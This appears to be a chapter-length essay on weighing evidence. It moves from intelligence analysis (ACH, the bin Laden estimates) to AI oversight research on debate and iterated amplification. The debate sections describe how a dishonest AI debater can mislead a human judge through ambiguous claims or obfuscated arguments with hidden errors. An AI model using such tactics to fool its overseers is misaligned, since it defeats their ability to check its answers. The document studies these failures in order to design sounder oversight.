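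Ignoring the positive ratings can be correct. Suppose a rating of −1 means the evidence had a 1 in 3 chance of turning up if the hypothesis is true, −2 means 1 in 9, and 0 or higher means it was practically certain. Adding the ratings is then equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the matrix favours centrifuges by 3 to 1. This gives the right ranking only if the hypotheses start out equally probable and the items of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. Also, the positive ratings usually don't all mean "practically certain". One fact might have a 50% chance under a hypothesis and another 95%, and ACH would treat both as if they made no difference.

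The independence assumption is the most troublesome. If the analyst gave size and material separate rows, each with a −1 for centrifuges, the two hypotheses would tie, even though the evidence would be the same. The second row might add very little. For example, if Iraq had disguised an order for centrifuge tubes by copying a rocket's specification, both the size and the material would have matched. ACH has no step for checking whether two rows have the same explanation or come from the same source, so Curveball's reports could have filled almost a hundred rows.

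### Tests of ACH

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation to two groups. One group learned the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and used it on a test problem, while the other used whatever method they liked. Both groups had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve facts about the man (such as which languages he spoke), and how common each fact was in each tribe. If the facts are independent within each tribe, the man has a 46% chance of being a Conda and a 31% chance of being a Dengo, even though the Dengo are the largest tribe.

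| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well facts distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Counted only inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |

Both groups did only slightly better than guessing. ACH made analysts think more about which facts were informative, but it didn't help them reach the right answer and seems to have distracted them from the population figures. Most of the ACH group also added up both kinds of evidence despite their training, so the experiment tests how analysts use ACH in practice rather than how well its official rule works. Nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix.

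The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The average error for a single tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Simple arithmetic made a much bigger difference. Scaling each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, and averaging the results from all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately. Averaging random numbers would reduce the error too, because it brings every estimate closer to 25%, but it did not improve the ranking.

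Later experiments have also been unfavourable to ACH. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and again found that ACH didn't make people's probabilities more coherent. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Students who had learned ACH were no better at looking for evidence that might clear the suspect than those who had only read about biases, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that people were less biased when the hypotheses were in the rows of the matrix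 instead of the columns, where ACH puts them.

These are good reasons not to rely on ACH for combining evidence, but they are less relevant to whether it could have prevented the mistake over Iraq. In the experiment with the tribes, the researchers supplied all four hypotheses and told the analysts to assume that the man's answers were true. The agencies' main failures were never seriously considering that Iraq had given up its weapons, and trusting a bad source. Dhami and colleagues argue that ACH is unlikely to do better on messy real problems if it doesn't help with a neat one. That seems right about weighing evidence, but a neat problem can't show whether ACH makes people think of a hypothesis they would otherwise have missed.

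### Separate ratings and overall impressions

There is strong evidence from other fields that experts do better when they judge the parts and let a formula combine those judgements. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled studies that compared two ways of using information about applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings. Either an expert formed an overall judgement from all the information (the *holistic* method), or a formula combined it (the *mechanical* method). The formulas' predictions correlated at 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' judgements. The formulas also predicted students' grades better.

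William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, found a smaller advantage across 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average than clinical ones. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in at most 16%.

One reason is that experts are inconsistent, and may weigh the same test score heavily for one applicant and lightly for the next. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even a formula that gives every factor equal weight often beats expert judgement. People still have to choose the right factors, and often have to supply the ratings as well.

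Daniel Kahneman describes a related case in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the 1950s, Israeli army interviewers chatted with recruits and formed a general impression of how well they would do, but these impressions were almost useless as predictions. Kahneman told the interviewers to ask factual questions about six traits, such as punctuality, and to score each trait before going on to the next. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better. Because the interviewers resented working so mechanically, he also let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall score, which predicted performance as well as the sum did. The overall impression became useful only after the interviewers had judged the traits separately.

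These results are encouraging for stepwise checking, but they come from tasks with many similar cases, the same few measurements for each, and outcomes that eventually become known. An estimate of one country's weapons programmes has none of these features. The formulas also mostly add up their factors, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable for judging job applicants but not drug trials, because an accurate count of the deaths can't make up for an investigator choosing which patients got the drug.

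A formula also leaves out anything that isn't one of its factors. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts, very reliably, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule it. Experts tend to find such exceptions far too often, which is one reason they predict less accurately than formulas. But in 2002 "our source may be a fabricator" was a real exception, and adding up the reports would have missed it.

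### Was bin Laden in Abbottabad?

In 2011, American officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports the probabilities that President Barack Obama heard at a meeting that March. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, most people said about 80%, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that these estimates left him more confused instead of more certain, and concluded that the chances were about 50/50.

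Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range like this always implies a single number. For example, two urns look the same, but 40% of the marbles in one are red and 80% in the other. If you pick an urn at random and draw a marble, it has a 60% chance of being red, the average of the two. Similarly, a president who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable should act as if the probability were 60%. If some estimates deserve more trust, the president should give them more weight. In an interview with WUSF (2014), Friedman said that by settling on 50/50, Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the lowest estimates, which were the least credible.

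Whether averaging is right depends on where the estimates came from. Suppose four people start at 50%, each see independent evidence, and arrive at 95%, 80%, 60% and 35%. The judge should multiply their odds, which gives about 61 to 1, or 98%, whereas averaging the four estimates gives only 67.5%. Even the person at 60% should make the judge more confident, because that person has found new evidence for the claim.

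But Obama's advisers did not have independent evidence. According to Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), Morell told the president that they were all looking at the same intelligence and differed because of their past experience. Those who had spent years successfully hunting al-Qaeda were confident, while those who had been through the mistake over Iraq were cautious. He also said that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence in the compound. Because the advisers shared the same evidence, multiplying would have counted it many times. Averaging was much closer to the right method, and since most people were at about 80%, a plain average of everyone at the meeting would probably have been well above 50%.

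An average alone doesn't show how much the probability might change if the agencies collected more information. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend telling the president this as well as giving him a single probability. In the urn example, if someone will reveal tomorrow which urn it is, the probability is 60% today but will be 40% or 80% tomorrow. That matters a great deal to someone who can wait to bet, but makes no difference to someone who has to bet now. Obama could wait, at the risk that bin Laden would move or learn that the Americans had found him.

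It would also have helped to know which part of the argument the advisers disagreed about. The CIA had found the compound by following a man it believed to be bin Laden's courier. Some advisers might have doubted that he still worked for al-Qaeda, while others might have accepted that but thought he was hiding someone else. A single percentage from each adviser couldn't show which doubt they held, and the two doubts called for different investigations.

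Bin Laden was there, and American forces killed him on 2 May 2011. His presence doesn't show that 95% was the best estimate. Someone who says 60% should be right six times in ten, so we can't judge from one raid whether that person was too cautious.

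## Debate: judging an argument by one of its branches

President Obama's advisers gave him percentages that didn't show where their reasoning diverged. A debate between two AI systems is meant to find that point, so that the judge can decide the whole question by ruling on one small claim.

### How one branch can settle the question

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with prime numbers. Suppose two debaters, whom computer scientists usually call Alice and Bob, disagree about how many primes there are below 1,000. The right answer is 168, but Alice says 169. The debate then goes like this:

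1. Alice says how many of the primes are below 500. She says 95, which is correct and leaves 74 for the upper half.
2. Bob says that the count for the upper half is wrong. (It should be 73.)
3. Alice splits the upper half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob again picks a part with a wrong count.
4. After about ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

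If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong too, so Bob can follow the error down to the last number, where Alice loses. If Alice had given the right total and counts throughout, Bob would have had no false count to pick and would have lost. With perfect play, the last claim is true exactly when the first one is. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number, and even a range of a trillion numbers would take only 40 rounds.

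Bob guides the judge's spot check. If Alice was wrong about one of the 1,000 numbers, a judge who picked a number at random would have a 0.1% chance of catching her. The single path is good evidence because Bob knew where the error was and chose the path that led there.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation took exponentially long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits of the transcript.

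The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. To pick the right half, Bob has to know how many primes are in each half, however large the range is.

### What the judge has to be able to do

Debate relies on stepwise checking in two places, because the judge has to see that the parts support the whole and has to settle the last claim. Both are easy with primes. Irving and colleagues consider a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Suppose the debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of the "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that the free functor must be unique. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, because it isn't clear that people can reason this way reliably or that they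 would notice a hidden flaw.

They also worried about questions where the judge has to weigh several lines of evidence, since a debate follows only one. They suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but they don't know whether it works in general. For uncertain evidence, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. That would avoid the mistake Haack saw in *Joiner*, because a weak study would count as weak evidence rather than as a failure.

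### Physics debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't. One debater was honest and the other defended a wrong answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One question was how the water level changes once a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside has melted.

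The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They were looking for a clear and systematic advantage for honesty, not just a statistically significant improvement over having no debate. They also left out some kinds of question, such as those where a debater could only say that something had been observed, because they didn't expect debate to work on them. For example, videos show how a falling slinky behaves, but neither the debaters nor the organisers could easily explain why.

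In the first debates, people simply took turns writing to each other. These debates were unreliable even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them, or change the subject. The team then made the format stricter. Each debater supported a position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in total, and objected to the other's claims. The next round was about one disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

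The stricter format made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a short claim taken out of context can mean several things. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't increase. If it means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that water spills over. A dishonest debater can defend whichever step is challenged by choosing the meaning that makes it correct, even though no single meaning makes both steps correct.

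The team's answer was *cross-examination*. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. If it consistently gives one meaning, the honest debater can attack the step that fails on that meaning. Otherwise, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Developers can easily copy an AI system, but for people the team proposed substitutes, such as rewinding and replaying the debate when someone's answer had changed. A judge can therefore assess the pieces of an argument separately only if their meaning stays fixed between them, and cross-examination is one way to keep it fixed.

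### True subclaims and dependent answers

Barnes and Christiano reported further changes in *Debate update* (2020). Two of them respond to problems that a holist might raise.

Every subclaim can be true even when the conclusion is false. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that the puncture method is better than open surgery for kidney stones because it succeeded in 83% of patients, compared with 78% for open surgery. Both figures are correct, so an opponent who could attack only the subclaims would lose. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to each round, asking which answer to the main question is better given these subclaims and answers. The honest debater can choose to debate that question and point out that the doctors used open surgery mostly on large stones.

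Debate largely meets the requirement of total evidence. The judge doesn't have to know what is missing from the argument, because the opponent has a reason to supply it. But the opponent can't supply evidence they don't know about. If a researcher reports one significant result and hides nineteen failed tests, an opponent who has never heard of those tests can only raise the possibility that they exist.

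The other problem is that answers can depend on each other. For example, multiplying Strevens's figures for Newton's theory (0.78) and its auxiliary (0.13) gives a 10% chance that both are true, but the correct figure is zero. Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, the answer to each subquestion assumes that its author's answers to the earlier ones are correct. If the dishonest debater says both claims are true, the honest debater gives 78% for the theory and then 0% for the auxiliary, assuming the theory is true. Multiplying these gives zero.

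If the conclusion requires every subclaim to be true, the debaters need only one probability for each subclaim, assuming the earlier answers are right, rather than one for every combination. They would need more if the conclusion could still hold with a few false subclaims.

### An error that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem that they couldn't fix. In one of the earlier physics debates, Barnes had played both sides. She was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong, because its conclusion implied that a perpetual motion machine was possible, but she couldn't find the faulty step. In an *obfuscated argument* like this one, the debaters know that there is an error, but neither can feasibly locate it.

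The simplest example involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. Alice nevertheless says that it is. She divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, and claims that neither range contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. But to say which, he would need to know roughly where a factor is, and if he could keep doing that as the ranges got smaller, he would find the factor itself. No published method can do this for such a large number in a reasonable time. (If the number were 2,021, Bob would soon find 43 and point to the range that included it.)

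So Bob has to guess at every split. Alice needs to cover only the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, since one of its two prime factors must be below that, but there are more than 10³⁰⁸ of those numbers. Bob's chance of ending at the factor is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁸. If he misses it, the debate ends with the true claim that some particular number doesn't divide RSA-2048, and Alice wins.

Stepwise checking works here because the judge could rule correctly on any single number. Like Duhem's physicist after a failed prediction, Bob knows that one of several claims is false but not which one. But each claim here is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of the others, so the only problem is that the search is too long.

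A rule that Alice loses whenever Bob says he is confident her argument has an error somewhere would not help, because a dishonest Bob could say this about a correct argument. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, the judge sees a long argument that one debater defends and the other disputes. Checking a single step would rarely help the judge tell which it is, because almost all the steps in the flawed argument are right too.

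Barnes and Christiano don't think that RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that errors are much easier to find in a proof that the test works than in a list of ranges. But they reported that, as far as they could tell, for every one of their physics questions, dishonest debaters could make arguments that a judge couldn't distinguish from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two that they partly wrote out had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater.

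They concluded that we can trust debate only when following a random path through the argument would have a fair chance of finding an error. That is true of an argument small enough to search, or one so robust that its conclusion would be wrong only if it contained many errors.

### Knowledge that doesn't come in steps

The hypothesis behind this work distinguishes knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning, such as logic or calculation, from knowledge gained by generalising from data, which is how someone who has solved many physics problems can sense which approach will work. Debate can directly check only the first kind. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend, in a reasonable time, with an argument whose every step a layperson could verify.

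In a discussion of the post, Barnes gave the example of a physicist who distrusts an argument because another approach to the problem feels cleaner. This is close to what Duhem called good sense. The physicist's judgement may be well founded, but it rests on hundreds of past problems at once, and no single one of them would convince a judge. An AI system trained on huge amounts of text probably knows many things this way.

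The distinction isn't sharp, since an expert's record of being right is also evidence a judge can check. But checking this record requires cases with known answers, which may not exist for the questions where people most need help. Barnes and Christiano suggest finding ways to trust what models learn from data without verifying each answer by debate.

### Writing out the whole argument

Another way to deal with obfuscated arguments is not to let Alice leave anything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, propose a debate with only three moves:

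1. Alice writes out her whole argument, in steps that a person could judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), which explains the method to a wider audience, uses the example of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions might be to search for studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Alice records every search, every verdict on a study and every calculation. If she accepted a study that an expert would have rejected, Bob points to that verdict, and the judge looks only at that study.

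The method is *doubly efficient* because the honest debater needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. Obfuscation no longer works, because Bob can go through the whole argument himself and doesn't have to guess which part contains the error. When people disagree about a step, Alice predicts how likely a person is to say yes, and Bob can challenge her prediction.

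The PCP theorem lets a checker verify a suitably encoded proof by reading a few symbols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it fails when some steps of an argument are human judgements, which one can ask for but not calculate. Competition between two debaters makes it possible to check such arguments, although *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols for these problems that need only one AI system.

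Doubly-efficient debate still depends on whether the steps are separate. If Alice's instructions are to assess one study at a time, neither she nor Bob has to ask whether all the studies used the same faulty test. The argument can follow these instructions perfectly and still be wrong, so someone has to add the question about shared flaws.

The other limitation is length. An AI system may have learned a shortcut from a huge body of data, and a version of its reasoning that people could check might be far too long to write out. If the system needs a million steps, and each takes a million steps to justify to a person, the full argument has a trillion. Alice could write down only her own million steps and expand the one that Bob disputes, but that brings back recursion, and obfuscated arguments with it, because Bob may not know which step is wrong.

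*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a partial remedy. Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If the copy claims, as Alice did, that a range contains no factor when Bob knows that it does, he has caught it making claims it can't back up. This requires problems that Bob knows the answers to and that Alice can't tell from the real ones, and for some kinds of problem, creating them is computationally hard.

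### Making Alice find the error

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the recursion but changes who has to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who also introduced the definition of stability, designed it so that Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each claim is, while Alice, the *prover*, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate, in proportion to the probability he gave it.
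2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rules of the debate determine what these probabilities imply about the original question. If the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains the difference, multiplied by the stake for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
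5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for it.
6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the claim is true, and Alice gains or loses by comparing that verdict with Bob's probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow from each stage to the next by a factor of ρ, the stability constant.

Suppose the question is whether most of 12 studies favour a drug, and 8 of them do. The majority disappears if 2 of the 8 are wrong, so ρ is 8 ÷ 2 = 4. With only one split, the stakes are 1/16 for the first answer, 1/4 for the comparison between Bob's estimates, and 1 for the judge's verdict. Alice truthfully answers yes. Her average rewards depend on what Bob does:

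| Bob's estimates | First answer | Comparison | Judge's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, and the truth about the studies | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 20%, then the truth about the studies | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| 20%, then estimates that fit it | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

In the second row, Bob's estimates for the studies imply that the answer is certainly yes, which contradicts his 20%, so Alice gains 1/4 × 0.8. In the third row, Bob avoids the contradiction by saying there is an 80% chance that two of the eight favourable studies are wrong. If every pair is equally likely to be the wrong one, each study has a 20% chance of being wrong. Alice picks one study and says that Bob's 80% for it is too low. The judge finds that the study does favour the drug, and she gains 0.2. In both cases, Bob loses more than he would have by telling the truth.

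This depends on stability. If the conclusion had required 100 claims to all be true, Bob could have kept his 20% consistent by giving each claim a 0.8% chance of being wrong. With the same stakes, Alice would have made only about 0.02 in total, so Bob would have benefited from lying.

Now suppose that Alice lies and says that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob doesn't know where the factor is, but he can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which fits his certainty that the number is not prime. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, before multiplying by the stake. Since she can't find the false claim either, she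 gains nothing on average, and the same is true if she says that 90% is too high.

To defend himself, Bob has to be able to say how the ten claims depend on each other. Giving a separate probability for each claim wouldn't have been enough. If the claims were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 35% chance that all ten were true, which would contradict his estimate.

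### What the theorem guarantees

*Completeness* means that an honest Alice can win. If she can answer every subclaim that might come up and split the question in a stable way, she can guarantee a certain average reward, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

*Soundness* means that a dishonest Alice can't do well. For any strategy of hers, Bob has one that keeps her average reward close to the honest reward times the share of questions she answers correctly, and it needs at most a limited multiple of her computing power. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Alice will lose with some true answers because she has no stable argument for them. These losses make the method less useful, but they don't reward her for lying.

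The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, since he has to consider every combination. The theorem's bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims, so each extra subclaim multiplies the bound by about eight. For the 12 studies, this factor is about 69 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the number of subclaims per step as a small constant. Dividing blame between hypotheses also takes a lot of computation because of the number of combinations.

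Soundness is also guaranteed only on average over many questions, not for each one. The theorem shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof constructs this strategy using a procedure that needs the right answers at every stage, so nobody could run the procedure on questions that people can't already answer. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

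This corrected version of the theorem, from July 2026, defines stability using the *marginal* (overall) probability of each subclaim instead of conditional probabilities.

### Does this solve the problem?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the original version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied there that the technical work impressed her, but that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated avoids rewarding obfuscated ones, but it also rejects honest arguments that need every step. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

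Barnes saw two reasons for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most true answers have a short, stable argument. She suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. The second was that somebody might design a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know where an error was. For example, mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma in a proof about prime tests is right, but nobody can quickly tell whether a given range contains a factor of a large number.

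Irving agreed with her and called for more experiments with people and for datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked why the result shouldn't count for more, since most people who knew about obfuscated arguments probably hadn't thought of them as a problem only for completeness. He also wanted to find out how often stable arguments exist. One of his ideas was a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. They would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau noted that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

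Barnes seems right that the theorem moves the difficulty without removing it. The difficulty was whether Bob can find the error, and now it is whether Alice can find a stable argument. The theorem is still progress, because it shows what kind of argument debate can handle. Brown-Cohen and Irving note that enough independent pieces of evidence make a stable argument possible, but that the judge then needs a reason to think they are independent. Six newspapers that printed the same agency story would not be enough, because they share a single source.

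The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob have similar abilities. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving answered that the method works only if Bob knows what Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't counter.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on the protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can then either win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Suppose Alice says that 8 of the 12 studies favour the drug, when in fact no majority does. At least two of her eight claims must be false, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. If she had said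 7 of 12, a single false claim could have created the apparent majority, and Bob could have objected that her conclusion was too sensitive.

If the argument has five levels, Bob's chance of following an error to the bottom is at least (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Over about 3,000 debates, he would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once. The full tree would have 12⁵, or 248,832, leaves. This guarantee holds for every question, unlike the earlier one. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

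Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, using its answers but not its workings. Some arguments are therefore too fragile for any such protocol to check efficiently. To do so, a protocol would need some knowledge of how the judgements relate to each other, like the knowledge that lets Barnes's mathematicians find a faulty lemma without checking every one.

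### Models that didn't learn the game

Even if honesty is the best strategy, a model may not learn it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate was about whether a particular answer was correct.

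The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) served as the judge, checking the last claim several times and taking a majority vote. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question in each round. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth round, so that the estimator had time to adapt to it, as recommended in the theory.

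Neither model improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover changed so little from its starting model that Guan and Hou think it would have behaved much the same without this training. They also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The largest took four days to train for 120 rounds, but the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

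A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests one reason. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. With subclaims like these, a correct verdict on the final subclaim is almost no evidence about the original answer, so the rewards were mostly noise.

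Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training, not merely to scale. Their evidence is weak. They acknowledge that the small models and limited computing power probably contributed, and the prover changed little during training, so we can infer little from the experiment about where successful training would have led. The experiment also didn't test obfuscated arguments, because the debates were short and included no deliberately hidden flaws. It does show that the rules of the game don't teach a model to split a claim into relevant parts, which the theorem assumes an honest Alice can already do.

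## Iterated amplification and factored cognition

In iterated amplification, the person who splits a question doesn't know the answer yet and has to build it from what the copies report, whereas the AI system that splits a claim in debate already has an answer to defend.

### Amplification and distillation

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest form of iterated amplification. If M is a model, Amp(M) is the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), then repeat this with the improved M. Letting the person use the model is *amplification*, and training the model to give the answers they reach together by itself is *distillation*.

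In practice, Christiano and colleagues ran four processes side by side:

1. The person takes a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to the model one after another, and writes an answer. The developers record every choice.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person.
3. The second model takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the first model's help.
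4. The first model learns to predict those answers without asking any subquestions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help. The model learns those answers, which lets the person answer slightly harder questions, and so on.

One of their five puzzles shows how this can work perfectly. Suppose a machine always rearranges 64 cards in the same way, and the question is where the card in position 5 will be after 32 rounds. The first subquestion is where it will be after 16 rounds. If the answer is position 40, the second subquestion is where a card in position 40 will be after 16 more. Nobody needs to know how the first copy arrived at 40. Each level doubles the number of rounds, so five levels get from 1 to 32. The hand-written program that replaced the person had to break down 6,000 to 24,000 questions per puzzle, whereas ordinary training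 needed tens of millions of correct answers.

Small errors can build up across levels of distillation. If each level made the model wrong an extra 1% of the time, and the errors were independent, the model would be right about 73% of the time after five levels and almost never after ten. In the experiments, however, models trained by amplification learned nearly as fast as models trained on the correct answers.

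The tree exists only during training. Christiano and colleagues point out that the finished model may solve a problem completely differently from the person, and may even treat it holistically. Amplification therefore requires only that working in small pieces can produce answers worth learning from, not that the model itself thinks that way.

### People consulting copies of themselves

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018) describes the ideal that this training is meant to approximate. A person named Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. *HCH* stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself.

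Readers of the post asked how the recursion ends. No copy does any work if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, but the recursion ends if he answers the easy questions himself and splits the others into smaller ones. Even then, more than one system may fit the definition. One reader imagined a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to repeat it, which would fit the definition as well as a sensible answer. Christiano agreed that there can be several solutions if the questions don't get smaller, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

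The same reader asked what HCH could do with ten levels if each person had one day and ten questions. That adds up to about 1.1 billion days of work, or 3 million years. Christiano guessed that it could roughly go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass on pointers to other copies. He said most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

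Each person sees the answers to their subquestions but not the work behind them, so the tree depends on separability at every level. In the example of the two transit designs, the answers about usefulness and cost both depend on how many people will travel. If one copy assumes 200,000 passengers a day and another assumes 100,000, each answer may be correct given its assumption, but weighing one against the other makes no sense.

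The person can avoid this by asking for a passenger forecast first and including it in both questions. In debate, an opponent who noticed the mismatch would have a reason to point it out. In basic amplification nobody has that role, so the person has to think of the problem unprompted. With pointers, the person could go back to a copy and ask which forecast it had used, but only someone who suspected a problem would do so.

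### Two versions of the hypothesis

Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays on factored cognition, argues that there are two factored cognition hypotheses. The one for debate is that every question has a tree of arguments for the right answer in which the judge can verify every leaf. The one for amplification is that HCH returns the right answer to every question. These differ because a good tree may exist even if HCH doesn't find it.

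For example, a debater who knows the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers can reduce the theorem to the claim that, given any finite list of primes, one can construct a prime that isn't on it. Multiplying the listed primes together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must all be new. A judge with school mathematics can follow each step, but many people who didn't know the proof would never think to ask about finite lists.

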